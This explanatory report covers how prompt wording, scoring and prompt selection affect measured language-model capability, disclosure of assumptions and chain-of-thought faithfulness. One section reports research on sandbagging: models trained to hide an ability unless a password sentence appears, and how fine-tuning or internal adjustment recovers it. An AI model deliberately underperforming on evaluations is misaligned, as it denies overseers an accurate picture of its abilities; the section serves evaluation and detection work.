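# How prompt wording affects what a language model discloses and what it can be seen to do

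## Prompts, capabilities and what counts as transparency

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next fragment. People direct it with a prompt, which is all the text the model receives before it answers. Holtzman and Tan argue in *Prompting as Scientific Inquiry*, a position paper for the NeurIPS 2025 machine-learning conference, that prompting is also the main way researchers have found out what these models can do. Developers train the models rather than program them, so they cannot determine a model's abilities from a design.

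The wording of a prompt can therefore mislead readers about what a model can do and about where its answer came from. A model may fail a task under one wording and complete it under another, so a careless prompt can make it look less able than it is. It may also fill in a missing detail without comment under one wording and point out the gap under another. A prompt can have one of these effects without the other. Five features of prompts can affect both: directions to reason step by step, clear goals, worked examples, vague requests and contradictory instructions.

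### What a model does with a prompt

In a chat product, the user's message is only the last part of the prompt. The system prompt comes before it and contains standing instructions that the user usually cannot see. *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024) gives a typical example: "You are an AI language assistant. Be helpful and harmless". OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company's models should behave, divides these instructions into system messages, which come from OpenAI, and developer messages, which come from whoever built the application. The term "system prompt" commonly covers both. The prompt also includes earlier turns of the conversation and any documents or web pages that the application has fetched.

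An example in the Spec shows how much the hidden part of a prompt can matter. A developer has set the model up as an agent for a recipe app, and a user asks for the latest sports news. OpenAI wants the model to reply politely that its expertise is in cooking. A user who didn't know about the developer's instruction could easily conclude that the model has no information about sports.

Software first cuts the prompt into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Harding and Sharadin describe the core of the model as a function that takes a list of tokens and returns a score for every token in its vocabulary. A separate procedure turns the scores into probabilities and selects one token. The software adds that token to the list and runs the function again. The system prompt, the user's message and the part of the reply already written enter the function as one list. The function can continue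 any text, but OpenAI notes in the Spec that it trained its models further on text formatted as conversations, in which the model writes only the assistant's part.

Why should a small change of wording change the result so much? One influential answer treats the prompt as evidence about which task the writer has in mind. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (2021) sets this out for prompts made of examples. The model has met many kinds of text in training, each produced by some underlying task or "concept", and its prediction averages over the tasks that could have produced the prompt:

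P(answer | prompt) = the sum, over all tasks, of P(answer | task, prompt) × P(task | prompt)

Suppose, for illustration, that 70% of requests to summarise a report call for a general abstract and 30% call for a briefing before a decision. A user adds the words "for the councillor who votes on Thursday", which are six times as likely to appear in a request for a briefing as in a request for an abstract. The weight on the briefing becomes 0.3 × 6 = 1.8, against 0.7 for the abstract, so the briefing's probability rises from 30% to 72%. The seven added words make a briefing the more probable task, even though the user never mentioned one.

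The model does not carry out this sum. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook on deep learning theory, explains that training builds an approximation of the rule into the function, which works well on familiar families of tasks and inherits whatever assumptions the training text contained. The 2021 argument also assumes a model that fits its training distribution exactly, and it covers only strings of examples, whereas most people now give instructions to models trained on conversations. The Bayesian account therefore explains well why wording matters but is a poor basis for predicting what any particular phrase will do.

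### Capability, performance and propensity

A capability is what a model can do under some suitable prompt, while observed performance is what it does under the prompt it gets. Psychologists and linguists have long drawn a similar line between competence and performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (2024) illustrates it with one student who lacks the knowledge but passes a test by cheating, and another who has the knowledge but fails out of anxiety. Performance can mislead in either direction, but the paper argues that people who study language models guard almost exclusively against crediting a model with competence it lacks.

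Definitions of capability differ in how much help from the prompt's wording they allow. Harding and Sharadin propose that a model has a capability, roughly, when it would reliably succeed if it "tried". *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) instead requires that average performance over a range of questions and prompts stay significantly above a baseline and hold up under minor changes of wording. A model that solves a certain kind of puzzle only when the prompt contains one particular sentence may miss that baseline when averaged over ordinary prompts. A company choosing a model for its customers would be right to care about that average, but a safety tester has more reason to count the puzzle-solving as a capability, since a determined user has to find the sentence only once. Harding and Sharadin's looser definition must still exclude prompts that contain the answer, because otherwise any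 model able to copy text would count as capable of everything.

*The Master Key Hypothesis* distinguishes latent capabilities, which prompting or direct adjustment of the model's internal state can bring out, from absent ones, which need further training. Elicitation means trying to bring out a capability a model has, through prompting, tools or training. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score under a given prompt and its score under the best known elicitation method.

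A model's result depends on both its abilities and its propensities, which are what it tends to do when several courses are open to it. *PropensityBench* (2025), a set of safety tests, distinguishes what models can do from what they would do. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, reports that the EU's code of practice for AI providers also requires them to look beyond capabilities to propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate (state falsehoods as fact).

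*Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how a system can fail a task it has the ability to do. The system has to choose the pot with more money in it. The red pot holds $100 and the blue pot $101. The system compares numbers perfectly well, but it has a slight preference for red, so it picks the red pot and fails. If the blue pot holds $200 instead, the same preference no longer matters and the system succeeds, though its arithmetic is no better. An observer who saw only the first choice might record that the system cannot tell which of two numbers is larger, when an instruction to ignore colour might be all it needed.

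The example also shows why Romero-Alvarado and colleagues measure capability and propensity differently. They model the chance of success with a curve that only rises as capability increases. For a propensity such as caution, the curve rises and then falls, because a system can be too cautious or not cautious enough.

A single failure can have several explanations. *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists ambiguous wording, chance variation between runs and software that misreads the answer, and concludes that one failed item is not enough to diagnose the cause. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes a model that lacks a capability from one whose capability was not invoked correctly, and describes how to tell them apart as an open research question.

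A prompt does not change the model's parameters, the numbers that training fixed. Harding and Sharadin therefore count it as a background condition of a test, not as part of the model. But a prompt can still add abilities as well as reveal them. *Beyond Prediction* (2026) summarises research that distinguishes two ways a model can use examples in a prompt. It can recognise a familiar task, even when the examples carry no correct labels, or it can learn a new pairing of inputs and labels that training never supplied. In the second case, the prompt teaches the model something new, though only for the length of the conversation.

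A fair comparison of prompts keeps everything else constant, because conditions other than wording can also affect the results. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that the company unintentionally lowered the "Extended" thinking time of its GPT-5.2 model in January 2026 and restored it on February 4. Someone who tried one wording in January and another a week after the fix could have credited the second wording with an improvement that came from the setting.

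### Three kinds of transparency

People call a model transparent for at least three different reasons, and a prompt can affect each of them separately.

Disclosure here means telling the user about assumptions and conflicts. When a user leaves something out and the model fills it in, the reply may or may not mention this. The October 2025 edition of the Model Spec calls fairly plainly for disclosure of assumptions. Where the user's intent is unclear, the model should give a robust answer or a safe guess, "stating assumptions and asking clarifying questions as appropriate". The Model Spec is less demanding about conflicts. The model should detect them and resolve them based on the higher authority and the purpose of the exchange, typically ignoring an instruction that a higher one overrides. If the user seems to have made a mistake, the model should ask before taking any costly action. A model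 could follow much of this guidance and still resolve a harmless contradiction without telling the user.

A model that does not mention a problem may have failed to recognise it, or may have recognised it and left it out. The disclosure gap helps to separate these cases. It is the difference between how often a model recognises a problem when asked about it and how often it mentions the problem unasked. Suppose 100 requests each lack a necessary detail. If a model identifies the missing detail in 90 of them when asked directly, but mentions it in only 20 when given the requests alone, the disclosure gap is 70 percentage points. The direct question is a leading prompt, and a model that claimed something was missing from every request would appear to recognise every problem, so a sound measurement also needs some complete requests.

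A model's account of its answer is faithful if it names what in fact produced the answer. The account most often in question is the chain of thought, the reasoning a model writes out before its final answer. Users at first had to request it. Holtzman and Tan trace its development from prompts that contained samples of written reasoning, through the instruction "Let's think step by step", to training procedures that led models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 to write a chain of thought without being asked. Models trained to do this are called reasoning models. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, credit the extra computation spent on intermediate steps with particularly large gains on complex tasks in mathematics, software engineering and science. The practice is now so normal that OpenAI, in its August 2026 update of the Model Spec, removed what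 it called outdated guidance for "pre-reasoning models".

A chain of thought is limited evidence of how a model reached its answer, for two reasons. First, the user may not see it. Under the 2025 Spec, OpenAI shows users and developers at most a summary of hidden chains of thought, partly because they may contain material that breaks the Spec's own rules and partly for competitive reasons. Second, the text may be incomplete or wrong. The model generates its final answer from both the prompt and the written steps, but nothing in the procedure forces those steps to mention everything in the prompt that affected the answer. Faithfulness is the degree to which written reasoning reports what produced the answer. Researchers have to test for it because a fluent explanation reads the same whether or not it is true.

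The remaining sense is visible capability, which is whether an observer can tell from the output what the model can do. A model that knows about sport but runs inside a recipe app has low visibility in this sense, even if its replies are honest. Output can also make a model look more capable than it is, as when it passes a test by cheating, meeting the letter of the test while defeating its purpose. Visible capability differs from a model's description of its own abilities. OpenAI's August 2026 update added a section headed "Be clear about capabilities and limits", but someone still has to check what a model says about its abilities against its performance.

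### One request written five ways

The following request is an invented example, not a test of any model. A council employee wants to give Councillor Osei a summary of a 60-page engineering report on a proposed flood wall before she votes on the wall on Thursday. The report's 31 recommendations fill three pages.

| Version | What defines it | Wording |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | It fixes the purpose and what a good answer contains | "Summarise the attached report for Councillor Osei, who votes on Thursday on funding the flood wall. She has no engineering training. In at most 200 words, give the cost, the number of homes protected and the strongest objection." |
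| Vague | It omits something needed to fix one correct response | "Summarise the attached report for Councillor Osei." |
| Contradictory | No single response can satisfy every instruction | "Summarise the attached report for Councillor Osei in at most 200 words. Reproduce all 31 recommendations word for word." |
| With an example | It includes a sample input and the desired output (an in-context example) | "Summarise the attached report for Councillor Osei. Here are last year's report on bus routes and a summary of it that she liked." |
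| With a reasoning directive | It calls for step-by-step reasoning, or for particular things to appear in the reasoning | "Summarise the attached report for Councillor Osei. First work out step by step what she needs from it, and list what you are assuming about her." |

A good answer to the clear version of the prompt is evidence that the model can brief a lay reader before a decision. The employee has left the model very little to assume, so the answer gives no evidence about whether the model would disclose its assumptions.

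With the vague version, the model has to choose a length, a focus and a level of detail. It might produce a careful page on soil mechanics that competently answers one reading of the request but is no use to the councillor. Anyone who marked that page against the needs in the clear version would record a failure but learn little about the model's ability. Adding a sentence to the reply saying that the summary assumes a reader with engineering training would improve only disclosure. The page would still be useless to the councillor, but the employee would know at once what to ask for instead.

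The contradictory version is likely to cause an error that is hard to notice, because a 200-word summary that follows the first instruction and drops the second still looks finished. If the employee needed the exact recommendations for the minutes, they may not discover the omission until the meeting.

If the bus-route summary ended by advising the councillor to vote in favour, the model might copy the recommendation along with the length and tone, and advise her to vote for the flood wall. When asked why, it might cite the number of homes the wall would protect. Even if that number were accurate, the explanation would be unfaithful if the advice came from the example.

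The reasoning directive is an explicit request for assumptions, so the reply will probably list some, such as that the reader has no engineering training and little time to read. If the employee combined the directive with the bus-route example, the reply could contain the same list, with both assumptions correct, above a summary that still ends with the advice borrowed from the example. That reply would disclose more than the reply to the vague version did, but it would omit the influence that mattered most to the councillor's vote.

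## When a low score reflects the prompt and not the model

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 requests like the one about the flood wall, and it handles 40 of them well. The 40% describes the model and the wording together. To separate the two, write s(p) for the model's true success rate under prompt p, meaning the share it would get right if the supply of similar items never ran out. The model's capability C is then the highest rate that any reasonable prompt brings out:

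C = the maximum of s(p) over all reasonable prompts p

A prompt is not "reasonable" if it supplies the ability being tested. *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of translating single words from French into English. Asking the model to imitate a professional translator is reasonable, but including a French–English dictionary in the prompt is not.

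Because C is a maximum, the best s(p) found so far is a lower bound on capability. Finding a better prompt raises this bound, and later failures can't lower it. A low s(p) doesn't set an upper bound on C. If a model fails all 100 items under one prompt, we can be 95% confident that its success rate under that prompt is below about 3%, but its rate under another prompt could still be 90%.

The elicitation gap ends at the best score anyone has achieved. There may be a further gap between that score and C, but nobody can measure it without finding a better prompt. Greenblatt and colleagues call a capability hidden from a developer or auditor if some prompt would bring it out but the developer or auditor doesn't know that prompt. They cite earlier research in which some models gave worse answers to users who introduced themselves as uneducated, but add that researchers know of only a few natural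 cases like this.

A score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if it reflects that ability. A model that picks at random gets about 25% on four-option questions, and one that cheats can get 100%.

### Formatting, and the software that marks the answers

In 2023 it looked as if even trivial features of a prompt could hide an ability. In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of each prompt, such as separators, spacing, capital letters and the numbering of answer options, and kept its meaning and examples the same. For each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, they sampled ten layouts and subtracted the worst accuracy from the best. The median difference was 7.5 percentage points, but differences reached 76 points with LLaMA-2-13B. A model with a difference that large scores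 at most 24% under its worst layout, so a tester who happened to choose that layout would probably have concluded that the model lacked the ability.

Layout also affected which model scored higher. When either LLaMA-2-13B or LLaMA-2-70B led by at least two points under one layout, the other led by at least two points under a different layout about 14% of the time. Larger models, further training on instructions and extra examples did not remove the problem.

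Some of this sensitivity may come from how answers are scored. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked whether the model gave the correct option a higher probability than the other valid options, rather than marking what it wrote. *Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang and colleagues, 2025) tested whether this method, and software that accepts an answer only in one exact form, exaggerate the effect of wording. The study compared conventional scoring with a second language model that judged whether each response matched the correct answer, using seven models, six benchmarks and 12 prompt templates.

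On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, the accuracy of Google's Gemma-2 under conventional scoring ranged from 25% to 90% depending on the prompt template, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With a language model as judge, the standard deviation was half a point. The ranking of the four open models also became much steadier, with the average correlation between templates rising from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means that the order never changes. On a mathematics benchmark, where the conventional software could already recognise equivalent expressions, the two methods gave similarly stable results. The instability therefore seems to come from rigid marking, which can be reduced without using a language model as judge.

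Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their data support this well for average scores but less well for individual questions. To check the judge, they had people mark the answers to 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 templates. On ARC-Challenge, 86% of the sampled questions got the same mark every time. On GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions, only 52% did. For the other 48%, whether Gemma-2 got the question right depended on the template. They tested newer models than LLaMA-2, so they did not establish how much of the 76-point difference came from scoring.

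Meincke, Mollick and colleagues at the Wharton business school found the same contrast between averages and single questions in *Prompt Engineering is Complicated and Contingent* (2025). They put each GPQA Diamond question to GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini 100 times under each wording. Changing "Please answer the following question" to "I order you to answer the following question" shifted GPT-4o's success rate on some questions by as much as 60 percentage points. The rate rose on some questions and fell on others, and the differences balanced out across the whole set.

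Luck is a poor explanation for the 60-point difference, even though it is an extreme picked from many questions. With 100 independent runs under each wording, the standard error of a difference is at most about 7 points. A tester who wants an average can safely ignore politeness, but a model that fails a particular question under one wording may be able to answer it under another.

A score can also conflate knowing the answer with following the prompt. Farajidizaji and Raina (2026), in *Task Competence Is Not Instruction Following*, separated the two by telling Qwen3.5 models to choose a wrong option in multiple-choice tests. On reading-comprehension questions it could answer, the smallest model still gave the right answer about 96% of the time, while the largest did so about 4% of the time. If scored on whether it followed the instruction, the smallest model would seem to have misread the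 passages, when it had understood them and ignored the instruction.

### What a prompt leaves out

By 2026, a prompt's layout mattered little to the strongest models, but information missing from the prompt still mattered a great deal. In *Much Ado about Prompting*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2026) studied three codebooks, the instructions researchers write for people who sort text into categories. One is for spotting promises in chat messages from an economic game. The other two are for judging how many steps of strategic thinking a player's message shows, one in a voting game and the other in a set of coordination games.

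Çelebi and Penczynski split each codebook into category definitions, a description of the game, the underlying theory (for the strategic tasks) and worked examples. They included, shortened or left out these parts in different combinations. They also varied the layout and wording of the shortest version, a one-line description, and of the full text. Between March 24 and April 6, 2026, they sent about 703,000 requests to four models: GPT 5.4, the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and the 397-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Qwen 3.5. They counted an answer as correct if it matched a label that two human annotators had agreed on.

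| Task | GPT 5.4, one-line description | GPT 5.4, full text | GPT 5.4, full text and examples | Other three models, full text and examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Promises | 73.2% | 74.2% | 88.2% | 72.0–86.7% |
| Strategic thinking, voting game | 47.4% | 81.3% | 84.0% | 78.3–83.6% |
| Strategic thinking, coordination games | 49.6% | 81.0% | 81.7% | 68.2–77.8% |

The paper's main reported result, 82–88% agreement with human annotators, is GPT 5.4's score with the full codebook and its examples. The other models scored lower on every task, sometimes only slightly. All these figures may be a little too high, because the test left out messages on which the two annotators disagreed, and those were probably the harder ones.

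The largest gain from adding text came in the voting game, where GPT 5.4 went from 47% to 81%. Unlike the French–English dictionary, the codebook doesn't give the model the ability being tested, if that ability is applying a given scheme. The short prompt asks for a level of strategic thinking from 0 to 3 without defining the levels, and a capable human annotator would struggle with it too. The full definitions added only one point on promises, a concept that will have appeared many times in any model's training data.

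With the full codebook in the prompt, changing the layout made a significant difference in only two of 48 comparisons. Telling the model to act as an expert, such as a behavioural economist, never made a significant difference by itself. Translating the codebook into another language and back changed accuracy by less than one point when the prompt contained no examples. Çelebi and Penczynski suggest that earlier reports of extreme sensitivity came from using small models or prompts with too little information about the task. They also found that extra material could worsen performance, as in the voting game, where the two smaller models did best with full definitions and little or no background.

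They also propose that if rewording a prompt doesn't change the results, the prompt probably says enough, but their own results make this doubtful for strong models. With the one-line description, nine of 12 layout changes made no significant difference to GPT 5.4's results, although it was getting about half of the strategic-thinking messages wrong. A tester who reformatted that prompt several times and saw a steady score near 47% might have concluded that this was the model's limit, but adding the definitions would have raised the score by more than 30 points.

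### The luck of the best prompt

Trying several prompts and reporting the best score reduces the risk of being misled by one bad prompt, but the reported score is likely to be too high. A tester can only estimate s(p) from a limited number of items, and the highest estimate is likely to be one that chance has raised above the true value.

Suppose ten prompts are equally good, each with a true accuracy of 70%, and the tester tries each on 100 items. The standard error of each score is

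√(0.7 × 0.3 / 100) = 0.046, or 4.6 percentage points.

If the ten errors are independent, the highest of the ten scores will on average lie 1.54 standard errors above the true value. That multiplier is the average maximum of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. The expected best score is therefore

70 + 1.54 × 4.6 ≈ 77%.

The tester would report 77% for a model that scores 70% under every one of these prompts. The best true s(p) is a lower bound on the model's capability, but the best observed score may exceed it. Trying more prompts increases the error. With 100 equally good prompts, the expected best score is between 81% and 82%. Testing more items per prompt reduces the error. With ten prompts and 1,000 items each, the best score would average about 72%.

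Testers usually run every prompt on the same items, which shrinks the excess of 7 points. An unusually hard set of items lowers all ten scores together, and this shared error gives no prompt an advantage. If the errors of any two prompts have a correlation of r, the excess is multiplied by √(1 − r), so an r of 0.75 halves it to about 3.5 points. The shared error remains in every score, however, and comparing the scores will not reveal it. If the 100 items happen to be easy, all ten scores are too high.

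The tester can remove the selection bias by picking the winning prompt on the first 100 items and then running it on 100 new ones. Luck on the old items doesn't carry over, so the expected score is 70% again. Sampling error remains, so a score of 70% on the new items supports a lower bound of only about 62% with 95% confidence. NIST, the US standards institute, has published a statistical method for the wider problem of estimating accuracy beyond the items in a given test. It applied the method to 22 models on three benchmarks and also estimated each item's difficulty.

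Measurements of prompt sensitivity need the same caution, because the gap between the best and worst scores includes luck in both. Ten equally good prompts with independent errors would show an average gap of about 14 points when each is tested on 100 items, and about 4.5 points on 1,000. Luck may therefore explain some of the 7.5-point median gap that Sclar and colleagues reported, but hardly any of a 76-point gap. Luck can also bias comparisons between models. A company that tries ten prompts on its own model and one on a competitor's could gain up to 7 points even if its model is no better.

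### Models with a known hidden ability

Nobody knows C for an ordinary model, so nobody can tell how far the best score still falls below it. Greenblatt and colleagues avoided this problem by building models with a known hidden ability. They trained a strong model to answer as well as it could when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. The password was usually an ordinary sentence, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", placed before and after the question. Most of the training prompts for the weak behaviour contained a wrong password, so that the model would learn to respond to the right one.

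The score with the password then measures the hidden ability, while an unsuspecting tester would see only the score without it. Greenblatt and colleagues tried to recover the hidden ability without using the password. Their main tests covered programming problems, mathematics, criticism of faulty code and MMLU, a large set of multiple-choice questions.

Their results on prompting are limited. They report that on MMLU, putting worked examples in the prompt was sometimes not enough to recover the hidden performance. But they had trained that model with a correctly answered example already in the prompt, so it had learned to do badly despite seeing one. They also made no special effort to protect any of the models against prompts designed to get around their training, which could make the locks too easy to open. For this reason, they call their models a poor fit for judging prompting methods.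 The experiment shows that a model can have a capability that ordinary prompts don't reveal, but it gives no general estimate of how much performance better prompting would recover.

Fine-tuning, which is further training on examples, recovered far more. For tasks with long answers, a single good demonstration often restored most of the hidden performance. MMLU took a few hundred demonstrations, perhaps because a one-letter answer gives the model much less to learn from than a full solution. Training on problems from one area of mathematics also restored performance in the others. On code criticism, training on reference answers left the model well short of its score with the password.

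The quality of the demonstrations mattered. When they came from Llama-7B, a weaker model, the locked model ended up better than Llama-7B but often far below its hidden level. Greenblatt and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers and needs no demonstrations. It recovered most of the performance on programming and code criticism, provided the weak model being imitated got some answers right. In mathematics, the imitated model, Pythia-1B, was so poor that the locked model hardly ever produced a correct solution to reward.

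A lock added by fine-tuning may be shallow, and so easier to undo than whatever hides an ability in an ordinary model. Greenblatt and colleagues tested this with very small models locked from the start of training. These needed two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, which is still a small number. Some concern remains, because the good behaviour may be much less prominent in an ordinary model than in one that researchers have just trained to produce it.

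Later work has mostly confirmed the advantage of training over prompting. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) studied models that underperform in tests (sandbagging). Prompting did not reliably recover their full performance, but training on one correct demonstration of the task worked every time. Training also sometimes improved models that had no hidden ability, so a higher score after training does not prove that the model was holding back. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) calls fine-tuning the most widely adopted approach.

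Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, adjusted the internal state of locked models to be closer to what it is when they perform honestly. On 11 password-locked models, this recovered 94–101% of the gap between locked and honest performance, about as much as fine-tuning. The adjustment that worked depended on how the researchers had produced the underperformance, so it is not obvious what to adjust when the cause is unknown.

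### What it takes to say "cannot"

Evaluation institutes now treat the search for a model's best performance as part of the test. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* aims to evaluate models at the upper limit of their abilities, using methods that range from carefully written prompts to external tools. The best-practice document from NAAIMES (2026), an international network of government AI institutes, places elicitation experiments at the design stage, before evaluators write the evaluation code and run the test. That order also makes it natural to save unused test items for the final measurement.

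NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which was open for comment as a draft until March 31, 2026, describes consistent practices as only beginning to emerge. The *autonomy evals guide* from METR, a research group that tests what AI systems can do by themselves, includes advice on allowing for elicitation gaps. It also warns that evaluators who dismiss genuine failures as spurious will overestimate the model.

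Before reporting that a model cannot do something, a tester should read a sample of the answers marked wrong, since the marking software may have rejected correct ones. The prompt should contain everything a competent person would need to do the task. It also helps to try prompts that give the model different information, because an uninformative prompt may fail in every layout.

Even a varied search can miss many prompts that work. If a tester draws 12 prompts at random from a large pool and all 12 fail, up to 22% of the pool could still work, at 95% confidence. Lowering that bound to 1% takes about 300 random prompts, all of which must fail. The bound is also of little use for predicting what a determined attacker could find, because the attacker will not choose prompts at random.

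Fine-tuning provides stronger evidence. If a model has trained on good demonstrations of a task and still fails on new items, it is much less likely that it only needed better wording. Success after long training is weaker evidence that the model already had the skill, because it may have learned the skill during that training. The method also works poorly when testers have no good demonstrations, as may happen when a model's hidden abilities exceed their own. Testers then can't conclude that the model is unable to do the task. They can only report its best score on new items, along with the prompts, tools and training that produced it.

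## What asking for step-by-step reasoning does to performance

When a model fails a task, one of the easiest things a tester can try is a reasoning directive, an instruction to write out intermediate steps before answering.

A reasoning-effort setting, which software sends along with the prompt, does a similar job. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, it controls how many reasoning tokens the model generates before it responds. OpenAI offers six levels for GPT-5.6, from "none" to "max". More effort makes replies slower. It also costs more, because *Exstill* (2026), a paper on a processor for language models, notes that OpenAI charges for reasoning tokens as output.

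Asking a model to explain an answer it has already given is neither of these. The explanation comes too late to improve the answer.

### Why written steps help

Suppose a hall has 14 rows of 23 chairs. Staff remove 38 and share the rest equally among four rooms. How many chairs does each room get?

If the prompt allows only a number as the answer, the model has to produce 71 straight after the question. It must multiply, subtract and divide in the single pass that scores the next token. That pass runs through a fixed number of layers in sequence, and an operation that needs an earlier result has to happen in a later layer.

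If the prompt asks for steps, the model might write:

- 14 × 23 = 322 chairs in the hall
- 322 − 38 = 284 chairs left
- 284 ÷ 4 = 71 chairs in each room

Once the model has written 322, that number is part of its input. The next line needs only a subtraction, and the line after that only a division. Mistakes also carry forward. A model that writes 312 on the first line will probably end up with 68.5 chairs per room, even if the rest of its arithmetic is correct.

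Step-by-step reasoning can greatly increase the sequential computation a model does before it answers. In a model with 64 layers, such as Qwen2.5-32B, a chain of dependent operations can run through at most 64 layers before the first token of the reply. If the answer is the thirtieth token, the chain can run through up to 30 × 64 = 1,920 layers, although only the written token passes from the end of one run through the layers to the start of the next.

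*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (2024) makes the same argument formally for transformers, the type of network behind these models. Without written steps, a transformer's depth limits how many operations it can perform in sequence. Writing out T steps raises that limit to T. *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2023) shows that a transformer gains little if the number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the input's length, and that many sequential problems may need steps in proportion to that length. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers* (2026) explains that, with no limit on steps, a transformer can imitate any computer program by writing the program's state and memory into the text.

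These proofs concern what a transformer could compute with the right parameters. They don't guarantee that training will produce those parameters, so experiments are needed to determine whether real models make good use of written steps.

### The original experiments

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, got models to write out steps by including worked examples in the prompt. Their arithmetic prompts contained eight sample problems. In one, Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans of three, and the problem is to find how many he has now. The ordinary version gave only the answer, 11, while the chain-of-thought version first showed that two cans hold six balls and that 5 + 6 = 11. The model then had to say how many apples a cafeteria has if it starts with 23, uses 20 and buys six more. It answered 27 after the ordinary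 samples and 9, the correct answer, after the samples with reasoning.

The benefit appeared only in models of around 100 billion parameters. Smaller models wrote fluent but illogical steps and did worse than they did with ordinary samples. On problems that needed a single operation, performance barely improved or got slightly worse.

Wei and colleagues also tested two simpler explanations. One was that the model just benefits from generating more tokens, so they had it write a row of dots as long as the needed equation before the answer. The other was that the reasoning only helps the model access relevant knowledge, so they had the model write the reasoning after the answer. Both variants scored about the same as ordinary prompting, so the content of the steps and their position before the answer both mattered.

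Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, showed that the samples were not essential. They began the model's reply with "Let's think step by step", let it write its reasoning, and then sent the whole text back with a phrase such as "Therefore, the answer (arabic numerals) is" added at the end. With OpenAI's text-davinci-002, accuracy rose from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on the harder school problems of GSM8K. Samples with reasoning still did better when the model was large enough. In the paper's comparison, such samples raised the GSM8K score of Google's PaLM 540B from 17.9% to 56.9%.

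The baseline prompt in these tests led straight to an answer, which left the model little room to reason. Its exact wording could also exaggerate the gain from asking for steps. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions, asking for steps raised text-davinci-002's score from 12.7% to 54.8% under one answer phrase. Under another, it lowered the score from 54.3% to 52.3%.

### Which tasks gain

Sprague, Yin and colleagues (2024), in *To CoT or not to CoT?*, searched 4,642 conference papers and found 110 that compared a step-by-step prompt with one asking for a direct answer. Step-by-step prompts raised average performance by 14.2 percentage points on symbolic tasks (such as tracking objects or sorting words), 12.3 on mathematics and 6.9 on logic. On other tasks, average performance rose from 56.1 to 56.8.

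Sprague and colleagues' own tests of 14 models on 20 datasets showed the same pattern. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the improvement from step-by-step reasoning came from questions where an equals sign appeared in the question or the model's output. They also separated planning a solution from carrying it out. Written steps helped mainly with carrying it out, and models did better still when they wrote the plan and left the calculation to a symbolic solver, a program built for such calculations.

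If written steps help by allowing more sequential computation, they should help most on problems that need many operations in a row. Kurtulush (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts*, tested this on three models without built-in reasoning. One condition limited output to 32 tokens for most questions, which left no room for written steps. The other used a step-by-step prompt and allowed up to 2,048 tokens. On MATH, a set of advanced mathematics problems, Qwen2.5-32B's direct answers were right 45.5% of the time when the problem involved one equation but only 15.4% when it involved seven or more. With written steps, the scores were 88.3% and 82.7%.

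Step-by-step reasoning raised the three models' scores by 54 to 68 points on the two mathematics benchmarks. It added at most 4.6 points on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, where the models scored between 69% and 95% without it. Some of those high scores may come from questions that were in the training data, so the small gains don't prove that the questions need little reasoning.

The step-by-step prompt lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score on HumanEval, a test of writing short Python functions, from 74.4% to 45.7%, but raised Qwen2.5-32B's from 62.2% to 85.4%. Kurtulush does not explain the drop. Oddly, the smaller model beat the larger one when both wrote code directly, so formatting or scoring may have played some part. Kurtulush had already corrected two scoring errors in an earlier version of the paper.

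### The value of steps and the value of asking for them

All these comparisons are between answers with written steps and answers given more or less at once. Someone using a current model is usually choosing between a plain question and the same question with an instruction to reason step by step. The instruction adds little if the model would write out steps without it.

*Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve* (Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured this second difference on GSM8K. Kurtulush had also tested two of the same models.

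| Model | Steps prevented (Kurtulush) | Steps requested (Kurtulush) | Plain question (Pushkin and colleagues) | "Let's think step by step" (Pushkin and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.1% | 91.1% | 88.6% | 90.9% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 13.8% | 73.6% | 67.3% | 81.4% |

The two studies marked answers differently, and Kurtulush used only 800 of the questions, so the safest comparisons are within each pair of columns. Qwen2.5-7B scored 68 points higher when it wrote out steps than when it didn't, but asking for steps raised its score by only about two points. Llama-3.1-8B still gained 14 points from the request, and Mathstral, a model trained for mathematics, gained 2.3. In an example from Pushkin and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B gives a wrong answer, reaches the right one while explaining, and then returns to the wrong one.

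Newer models write steps even when their built-in reasoning is off. Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Inertia*, turned it off or down to its minimum in six models and had a language model judge whether the text around each answer contained any real inference. DeepSeek-V4-Flash still reasoned in 99.9% of its replies to open-ended mathematics questions. On yes-or-no questions, most of the six models usually gave the answer alone.

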